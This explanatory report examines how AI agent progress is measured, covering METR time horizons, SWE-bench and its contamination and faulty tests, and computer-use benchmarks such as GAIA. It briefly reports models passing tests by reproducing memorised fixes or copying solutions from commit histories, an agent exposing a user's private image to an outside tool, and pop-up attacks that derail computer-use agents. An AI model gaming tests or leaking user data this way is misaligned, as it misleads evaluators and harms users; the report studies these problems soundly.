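METR changed its task set and statistical methods several times in 2026, and the newest agents repeatedly came close to the limits of what it could measure.

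| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Task set grows from 170 to 228 tasks | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days |
| 20 February | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon of about 12 hours, after the March correction |
| 3 March | METR corrects a mistake in the curve fitting | Recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 20% |
| 8 May | METR adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
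| 20 November | METR adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | Leading agents complete tasks of about a working week |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision, which came out five days before the 2026 Report, too late for the writers to use. With the new tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, which made the trend from older to newer models steeper. Among models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 remained about seven months, but METR had not retested the oldest models.

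Progress in early 2026 surprised some METR staff. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in January she had forecast a leading 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February, and she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, whereas under the 2026 Report's projection agents would not have reached one hour until the summer. Part of the difference comes from the new task set, but the result is still evidence for a doubling time shorter than seven months.

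The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), replaced a task set that the best agents had almost exhausted. Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

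A rough check supports the faster rate. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Fifteen months of growth would bring that to about 10 hours with a seven-month doubling time and to about 31 hours with a four-month one, which is closer to a working week of about 40 hours. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between.

### Software tasks and automatic scoring

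Critics often point out that the measure covers mainly software. METR agrees that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It replies that follow-up studies found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. The First Key Update cited this work, noting that AI systems seemed to be improving about as fast at self-driving and at operating a computer through its screen as at software tasks, but that they performed worse in both and the evidence was less robust.

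This reply supports the trend in task length but concedes the criticism of the absolute figures. An agent with a half-hour time horizon in programming does not necessarily have the same horizon in law or accounting, and it is doubtful that any single number can describe a system with such uneven abilities.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work. A program scores every original task, so each needs a result that software can check. No task involves other people or agents, and few involve a scarce resource or severe consequences for a single mistake. The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. Bengio and colleagues repeat part of this criticism in the 2026 Report and warn that such differences may make progress look greater than it is.

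Kwa and colleagues tested the objection by counting how many of 16 "messy" features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. Yet agents improved about equally fast on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

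The test is useful but covers a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, so even the "messy" half of the set was fairly tidy. By comparison, the team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

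In the November update, METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the training method behind much of the recent progress works best where software can check the answer. The tidiness objection has therefore become more important as horizons have grown, because few week-long jobs end with an automatic test.

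### Few long tasks and wide error bars

The reliability of a horizon estimate depends on the tasks near that length. *How to game the METR plot* objects that leading models' progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. It argues that this is too few to support large conclusions about competition between countries or the arrival of human-level AI.

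METR accepted that it needed more long tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. This problem gets worse as agents improve, because testing them requires longer tasks, and it is expensive to pay professionals to spend days on a task they may not finish.

About 15% of METR's task set is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the drop occurred because the model is especially good at this kind of problem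 and a few such tasks can change the overall estimate.

METR's estimates for recent models have wide error bars. Its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, in late 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR attributed the high upper bound to the shortage of long tasks and did not consider it a plausible measure of the model's ability. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, who advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

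The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve flatter, which keeps it higher for long tasks. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The mistake that METR corrected in March had also made the curves too flat.

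METR's main defence is that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. If tasks of a certain length are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth will change little. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, broadly supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

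That defence works better for errors in timing than for changes in the task set. The January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although many of the tasks stayed the same. Together, these checks strongly support the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, but they give much weaker support to any precise figure for a horizon or doubling time.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

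The method uses the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI system than a three-minute one.

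Equal multiples of task length therefore do not always mean equal progress. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise in the 2026 Report from under 10 minutes to half an hour falls mostly or entirely within the flat range, so the underlying ability may have improved less than a threefold increase suggests. The later rise to many hours is more impressive for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, and METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty.

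The result also depends on whose time METR measures. Its contractors are skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects, using real issues from that project. The contractors took five to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times but were lower than those expected from the maintainers' times. The comparison covers only a few issues. The gap is probably smaller on METR's regular tasks, which are designed to need little background knowledge.

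METR, by contrast, lowers the horizons by counting only successful human attempts towards a task's length. A hard task that most people abandoned can therefore appear shorter than it is, and an agent that completes it gets too little credit. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excluded them because many people seemed to give up for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on quickly.

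METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. By that standard, the half hour in the 2026 Report is the time a capable programmer would need in unfamiliar code. An employee who knows the code well might do the same job in a few minutes, so an agent with a half-hour horizon would save that employee much less than half an hour.

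## Software engineering results

METR's time horizon combines tasks of many lengths into one figure. The reports' other main evidence on agents that write software is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. All three long editions and the First Key Update use it, making it the series' longest record of agents' abilities. The best scores rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 80% in early 2026, but the set of tasks changed during that period, and by early 2026 the benchmark was a poor measure of further progress.

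### How SWE-bench works

Many software projects keep their files and the files' history in repositories on GitHub, a website where developers work together. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned past issues and pull requests into a test for AI called *SWE-bench*.

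For each task, the evaluator restores the repository to its state before the fix and gives the AI system the text of the issue. The system must write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The system solves the task only if all the tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

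Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The human fix changes only 33 lines in 1.7 files on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the code to change. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had changed, its score rose from 2% to 4.8%. When they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files, it rose to 5.9%.

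### What the Verified subset changed

A correct patch can fail these tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes three causes in the original set. Some tests were so specific that they rejected valid fixes. Some issues could be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests could fail because of the computer's setup, such as its Python version.

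In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and three experts judged each one independently. They kept 500, which OpenAI published in August as SWE-bench Verified. The scoring rule stayed the same, but scores on the two sets are not comparable because removing tasks that hardly any system could pass raises scores even if AI has not improved.

### One task, step by step

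One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Two parts of the code check usernames against the same pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them allows one or more, and the `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so "anna" followed by a newline passes the check.

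An agent might search the repository for the username check, open `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` and find both copies of the pattern. It could then run a short script to confirm that a username ending in a newline passes. The human-written patch changes two lines, replacing `$` in each copy with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

A hidden test for this issue would submit a name with a newline at the end and check that Django rejects it, which the old code fails to do and the new code does. Tests with ordinary names would catch a patch that rejected every username. An agent that corrected only one of the two copies would get no credit if the tests covered both, even though it had understood the bug.

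### The scores in each edition

| Edition | Tasks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Full SWE-bench | 7.1 times the accuracy of a GPT-4 baseline |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | "High-quality subset" | 22% in April 2024, 45% in August 2024 |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | Sample of GitHub tasks | 41% for o1 |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Almost 0% in early 2024, about 40% in late 2024, over 60% in 2025 |
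| 2026 Report, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Chart up to November 2025, with no score in the text |

In the Interim Report, Bengio reported a 7.1-fold rise over GPT-4 baselines on a benchmark of "autonomous software engineering". Bengio did not name the benchmark in that sentence but cited the SWE-bench paper (reference 441). Jimenez and colleagues measured scores of 1.31% for GPT-4-turbo and 1.96% for Claude 2, the best model in their original comparison. Claude 3 Opus, which they added later, scored 3.79%.

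The Interim Report gives no percentages for the rise. If the baseline was close to GPT-4-turbo's 1.31%, a 7.1-fold increase would bring the score to about 9%, or to 14% if the baseline was Claude 2's higher score. The improved agents therefore probably still failed at least 85% of the tasks, which is consistent with the same passage, where Bengio describes agents as unreliable.

The baseline was also weak for a reason unrelated to the models' programming skill. In the main results of the SWE-bench paper, a keyword search selected some files, and the model had to write its patch from those in one attempt. At one of the length limits the researchers tried, the search found none of the right files in almost half of the tasks. An agent can search the repository itself, run the code and try again, which probably explains some of the 7.1-fold rise.

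According to the 2025 Report, the best system's success rate on a "high-quality subset" of SWE-bench rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. The subset is presumably SWE-bench Verified, which did not exist in April, so someone must have scored the April system on it later. The Report also gives 41% for OpenAI's o1, which was announced in September. The 45% is the record for any combination of model and scaffold, whereas the 41% is OpenAI's own result for one model, so the lower figure does not mean that agents got worse. The Report places o1 at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

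The Chair's note on o3 shows the model's SWE-bench score in a chart but does not state it in the text. Bengio took o3's results as evidence that progress might stay fast or speed up, and that giving a model more computing power for each problem could overcome earlier limits. He added that this generally makes models more expensive to use. A high score may therefore depend on spending more than an ordinary user would to fix a small bug.

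The First Key Update reported that the best models solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified. It also described a change over the same months from simple assistants to agents that plan, write code, test it and fix bugs, though only in fairly simple projects and under idealised conditions.

The figures in different editions are not directly comparable. The First Key Update puts the best score in late 2024 at about 40%, below the 45% that the 2025 Report gives for August 2024. Its figure of "over 60%" is also lower than OpenAI's figures for the best score, which are 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. The First Key Update relied on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and differences in scaffolds probably explain much of the gap. Scores rose steeply in all the sources, but a difference of five or ten points between two sources means little.

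The 2026 Report gives SWE-bench less prominence. Bengio and colleagues included it in a chart of several benchmarks and based their main claim about coding on the half-hour tasks discussed in the previous section. They also cited a test of AI research engineering on which agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but worse at eight-hour ones.

The reports' summary of what most experts agree AI can do became more cautious even as benchmark scores rose. In 2025 it included "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks", but in 2026 it listed writing code for "narrow, well-defined software tasks". The new wording fits the 2026 edition's emphasis on the gap between test results and performance in practice. Bengio and colleagues warned that even a score of 90% on a programming benchmark would not imply that a model can build working applications.

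### What a pass shows about professional work

To solve a SWE-bench task, a system must find the right few lines in a large codebase and change them so that the software passes the tests. This is much closer to a programmer's job than answering exam questions or writing a short function from scratch, which most earlier coding benchmarks tested.

The tasks are still an unusual sample of a maintainer's work. Jimenez and colleagues kept only about 2.5% of the pull requests they collected, all from popular Python projects, which tend to be better maintained and tested than most. Someone had already judged every issue in the set worth fixing, fixed it and covered it with a test. SWE-bench does not test maintainers' other work, such as deciding whether a report describes a real bug, asking the user for missing details, choosing between designs and turning down requests.

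The hidden tests are also a limited check on the patch. About 60% of the tasks in the full set have only one test that fails before the fix and must pass after it. The typical task has about 50 more tests that check whether existing features still work, so a patch that causes obvious damage will usually fail. But a patch that handles the one tested case and misses similar ones can pass.

Code can also pass its tests without being ready to merge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The First Key Update cited one study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human solutions and used far more memory, and another which found that AI code was often more complex and harder to maintain. A benchmark that checks only whether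 tests pass would miss most of these faults.

Models also struggle with large changes to code. According to the 2026 Report, they were good at generating code and converting it from one form to another, but had trouble making decisions about a program's overall structure and reorganising code across several files. The average SWE-bench fix changes fewer than two files, so a system can score well without being good at either.

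### Studies of programmers at work

The reports also cite studies of programmers using AI at work. Most involve an assistant, often a code-completion tool, so they do not measure what an agent can do alone, but they do test whether AI's skill at writing code saves working time.

Most of the cited studies found a benefit. The 2025 Report cites productivity gains from GitHub Copilot of 8–22% in one study and 56% in another, the latter marked with the asterisk the report uses for work by AI companies. The First Key Update adds large experiments at several major companies, in which developers with code-completion tools finished 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours, each task took them about 21% less time. This is consistent with the 2026 Report's summary that some studies found developers completing certain tasks 20–30% faster.

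In a smaller controlled study, by contrast, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools on large, complex codebases they knew well. The First Key Update suggests that, because they knew the code well, they may have been faster making changes directly than coordinating with an assistant. In the workplace experiments, less experienced developers gained more from AI, which supports this explanation.

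Both results can therefore be right for the people studied. A study of sixteen developers is too small to give a precise figure for experts in general, but it is a good reason not to apply the average gain to everyone. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers also suggests that people who already know the code have less time to save.

The developers in the smaller study also believed that AI was making them faster. This weakens the 2025 Report's evidence from surveys in which developers considered themselves more productive with AI, because people's impressions of their own speed are a poor substitute for timing them.

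Faster coding can also create work later. The First Key Update cites studies in which AI tools introduced "technical debt", especially when developers added the code without enough review. Technical debt refers to shortcuts that help now but make the software more expensive to maintain. An experiment that counts finished tasks over a few weeks would not measure the added maintenance work.

By 2025, AI assistance was common, but agents were less so. In that year's Stack Overflow survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, while 47% somewhat or highly mistrusted them. Most respondents did not use the more agent-like coding systems. Another study estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that US open-source contributors produced in 2024. All these studies cover tools from 2025 or earlier, so neither the gains nor the slowdown is an estimate for the much more capable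 agents of late 2026.

### Memorised answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which AI companies also use to train models. A model may therefore have been trained on the human fix for a task it is tested on, a problem known as contamination. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on tasks from 2023 onward. Most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones when given the right files.

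The SWE-bench paper also noted that researchers could keep adding issues from after a model's training. SWE-bench Verified lost that protection because its 500 tasks are fixed, and each new generation of models trains on more recent data. By October 2025 there were signs of contamination. The First Key Update cites an analysis in which models' word-for-word overlap with Verified problems reached 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. It also describes LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to limit contamination. Without external tools, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

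In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, despite the 2024 review. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the human solution that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention, and a further 5.1% had other problems.

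One faulty task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests can run. In another task, the human developer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one.

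The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model had found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A system with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, even if every other task was sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was almost no room left to measure improvement.

OpenAI also found that models could pass the faulty tests by reproducing memorized answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 rounds, and all three could reproduce human fixes or exact details of some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix described above, including the new pattern and the line numbers.

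OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over the previous six months. This shows that a lead of a few points on Verified is weak evidence that one model programs better than another, though it does not prove that memory caused the rise.

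Contamination is less likely to explain the whole climb from a few per cent to 80%, because METR's time horizons also rose steeply over the same period on different tasks, most of which are not public. The long-run improvement that the reports describe is therefore probably real, although the exact scores are unreliable.

### A harder successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit with a similar result. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation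 less than a year after making it.

If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken ones. Some of those points may come from tests so lenient that they pass incomplete fixes, which was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Others may come from copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

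OpenAI traces many of the faults to the source of the tasks. People wrote the issues and pull requests for each other, often during long discussions, and they wrote the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing AI. This costs more, but it would also keep the answers out of public code until the test is in use.

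## Computer use and work outside programming

A programming agent works almost entirely with text and can run tests to check its work. Most other office work happens in browsers, spreadsheets, email and company software, all designed for people using a screen and mouse. The reports have less evidence on this work than on coding, and the results vary more. In 2025, the best agents answered about 65% of the questions on one web research benchmark, but the best model completed only 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning trips and making purchases.

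### How an agent operates a screen

A user might ask an agent to order two packs of A4 paper from an online shop for under £15. The scaffold opens a browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model outputs an action, such as clicking at a point 640 pixels from the left edge and 90 from the top, where it has located the search box. The scaffold makes the click and returns a new screenshot, which shows the cursor in the box. The model then outputs the words to type, and the next screenshot shows a list of products. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

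The next screenshot is the model's only evidence of whether an action worked. If a cookie notice covers the search box just before the model clicks, the click lands on the notice. The model then has to detect that the box is still empty, close the notice and try again.

Some agents read a web page's underlying text instead of a screenshot or alongside it. The browser can supply a numbered list of the buttons, links and boxes on the page, and the model picks one by its number. This makes clicks more accurate, but the list can be very long and may omit what a chart or picture shows. Screenshots work with almost any program, including old company software that agents cannot access any other way.

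### How this differs from writing code

A programming agent refers to files by name and to lines by number, whereas an agent that works from screenshots has to judge where things are on the screen. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues note that models often do badly at basic spatial tasks, such as counting the objects in a scene. If a page has a "Delete" button beside each of twenty records, an agent that clicks one row too low deletes the wrong record.

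Websites change while the agent is working. Prices move, items sell out and sites log users out, whereas a copy of a code repository stays the same until the agent edits it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that agents that search the live web and chain several steps can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

The agent usually has no test to run at the end. In the paper example, a confirmation page shows that the order went through, but not that the agent chose the right size or delivery address. The agent can reread the order, but if it misunderstood the request, it may well misunderstand it again.

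Many actions are also hard to undo. A developer can discard a bad patch before anyone uses it, but nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment. The failures documented in the 2026 Report include one in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Repeated attempts therefore help less with tasks like placing an order than in programming, where an agent can write three fixes and keep the one that passes the tests.

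Researchers avoid some of these problems by testing agents in closed environments. The WebArena benchmark provides working copies of websites, and OSWorld provides a desktop computer with real applications. In both, a program usually checks the result, for example by looking for the right order in an online shop's database. These checks make scoring easy and consistent, but an ordinary user would not have them. The First Key Update gives no score for either benchmark.

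### GAIA and the Interim Report

The Interim Report's main evidence on agents outside programming was a 2.2-fold rise in accuracy on a benchmark of "general problem-solving". Bengio cited *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) as the source, which tests AI assistants on 466 questions that people find conceptually simple but that require reasoning, web browsing, tool use and handling images or other files. Most new benchmarks at the time were becoming harder for people, but Mialon and colleagues chose easy questions because they thought that general intelligence depends on answering them as dependably as an average person does.

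*AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running agents, describes GAIA's three levels of questions. Level 1 questions need at most five steps and few tools, Level 2 between five and ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 long sequences of steps and varied combinations of tools.

In one Level 1 question, the agent must work out how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record pace, rounded to the nearest thousand hours. It has to find the Moon's smallest distance from the Earth, given on Wikipedia as about 356,400 km, and Kipchoge's record, which was 2 hours, 1 minute and 9 seconds for 42.195 km in 2022. At that pace, 20.9 km per hour, the run would take about 17,000 hours, so the answer is 17.

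None of the steps is difficult, but the agent can fail at any of them. It might use the Moon's average distance or misread the units of the answer. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on an agent built for GAIA, states that each question has one correct answer and that the score counts exact matches. An agent that replied 17000 would therefore get no credit, even though its arithmetic was correct.

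In the original study, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it access to outside tools, answered 15% correctly. The Interim Report gives no percentages, but if its baseline was that 15%, a 2.2-fold rise would bring the improved agents' score to about 33%.

The 33% is still well above the 9% to 14% implied by the 7.1-fold rise on SWE-bench, so the larger multiple came from a much lower starting point. In early 2024, agents probably solved a higher share of GAIA questions than of real programming issues, but the tests are too different to show that agents were better at research than at coding.

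The Interim Report describes SWE-bench and GAIA as measuring performance on "complex and economically useful tasks". This description fits SWE-bench better, since GAIA includes questions of little economic use, such as how long a run to the Moon would take. *AIOS* notes that GAIA also leaves out actions such as uploading files and posting comments. GAIA therefore tests whether an agent can find and combine information, which is part of many jobs, but not whether it can make changes safely.

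### From 33% to 65% on GAIA

The 2025 Report listed web browsing, shopping and research assistance among the uses of agents. According to the Report, agents could succeed at tasks of low to medium complexity but failed at tasks that needed many steps.

GAIA results from the same period are consistent with this. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported that its agent, Omne, ranked first on GAIA's test set with 40.5%, less than two months before the 2025 Report's cut-off date. If Omne classified a question as needing no outside information, a component built on OpenAI's o1-preview answered it directly. Otherwise, a team of agents running on GPT-4o used a search engine, a web browser and a file reader. Much of this work probably involved reading text rather than operating a visual interface.

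*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks, tested 14 models with two scaffolds. The best combination of model and scaffold correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions.

| Date | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | GAIA, 466 in all | 92% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | GAIA, 466 in all | 15% |
| By May 2024 | Improved agents in the Interim Report | Not stated | About 33% (estimate) |
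| October 2024 | Omne | 300 with secret answers | 40.5% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 with the leaderboard's own scaffold | 165 with public answers | 64.8% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to some questions and kept 300 secret for official scoring. Omne scored 46.1% on the public questions, over five points more than on the secret ones. The public questions may be easier, but a model may also have seen their answers in training, and an agent with a search engine could find them during the test. Some of the rise to 64.8% may therefore come from the choice of questions.

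The leaderboard also recorded what each test cost. Claude Opus 4 cost $666 for the 165 questions, or about $4 each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored 64.2% with the same scaffold for $122. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.6 points higher, a difference of one question, but cost more than five times as much. The scaffold also seems to matter, since Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% and cost $1,686 with a different one, although its reasoning setting was different too. A ranking by accuracy alone would not show these differences in cost, which matter to a company deciding whether to use an agent for routine research.

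All these scores are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, the newest model among the leading results, came out in August 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, so 64.8% does not represent how well agents perform in late 2026.

### Simulated workplaces and open-ended web tasks

The First Key Update contrasted progress on benchmarks with three studies of more realistic work. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in customer service simulations. In a simulation of a small software firm, where the 175 tasks included gathering information and communicating by email, they completed 30%. On open-ended web tasks such as planning trips and making purchases, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

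The customer service study, CRMArena, has the best evidence of realism, because experts in the field judged its simulations realistic in 90% of cases. This makes its tasks relevant to the job but does not show how hard they are. The First Key Update gives no human score for any of the three studies, so their results are much harder to interpret than those from GAIA, where people scored 92%. If trained staff completed 95% of the customer service tasks, a score below 40% would mean that agents were far from able to do the job. The gap would be much smaller if staff completed only 60% because some requests were ambiguous or the software was awkward.

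The update suggests that agents did poorly partly because they could not build up knowledge of an organisation or adapt through working relationships, as human colleagues do. This explanation is plausible for real firms but less convincing for simulations, where a human test-taker would also start without colleagues or experience of the firm. Misread screens, missed steps and misunderstood requests are more likely causes of failure in simulations, although the update does not break down the failures by cause.

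In another study, agents did better when developers trained them to complement human workers rather than to work alone. The First Key Update also cites research in which AI raised productivity in customer service. These results are compatible with the low scores in the simulations. If a system drafts good replies to half of all customers, an employee can save time by using those drafts and discarding the rest, but a company could not leave the system to answer customers unsupervised.

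The update's figures on business use are harder to interpret. It cites a study in which companies had successfully put only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems into production, compared with 40% of general-purpose language models. Many of these systems were probably not agents, and a project can fail because of its cost, poor data or reluctant staff. The figures show that adoption was difficult but provide little evidence about whether agents could do the work.

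### Travel, pop-ups and freelance work in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report cites a survey of 67 deployed agents from December 2024, most of which specialised in either computer use or software engineering. It also gives the example of ChatGPT Agent, a newer product that could search the web and make slides from what it found. The survey shows what developers were selling, but neither it nor the single example establishes how often agents succeeded at these tasks.

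The same edition states that agents "cannot yet perform more complex tasks such as planning and booking travel". For the travel example, it cites *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, before ChatGPT Agent and most of the other products in the report existed. The claim was probably still right about unsupervised bookings when the edition was finished, since the 12% result from 2025 covered similar tasks. But a reader could easily mistake it for the result of a recent test of the products named beside it.

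Bengio and colleagues also write that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task. They cite *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-Ups*, which, as its title indicates, tested deliberate attacks. Pop-ups designed to fool an agent are harder to handle than ordinary advertisements, so the study is good evidence that agents were easy to manipulate but weaker evidence that everyday advertisements often stopped them.

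For office work, the edition again cites the simulated software firm and adds OdysseyBench, a benchmark of long tasks in office applications. It uses both to support the claim that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks get longer, but gives no scores from either in that passage.

The 2026 Report also mentions four newer benchmarks that come closer to paid work. GDPval and the AI Productivity Index measure performance on economically valuable tasks, while the Remote Labor Index and UpBench use real remote or freelance work. The report marks all four with the asterisk it uses for company research. It presents them as examples of better evaluation but does not include AI systems' results, which would have given policymakers the most direct evidence on agents outside programming.

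Elsewhere, the edition gives figures on demand for human freelancers. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. These changes began when ChatGPT was a chatbot that returned text for a person to use. They suggest that customers were replacing some freelancers with AI tools, but not that an agent could handle a freelance project from the client's first message to the finished product.

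### Why results outside programming lag behind

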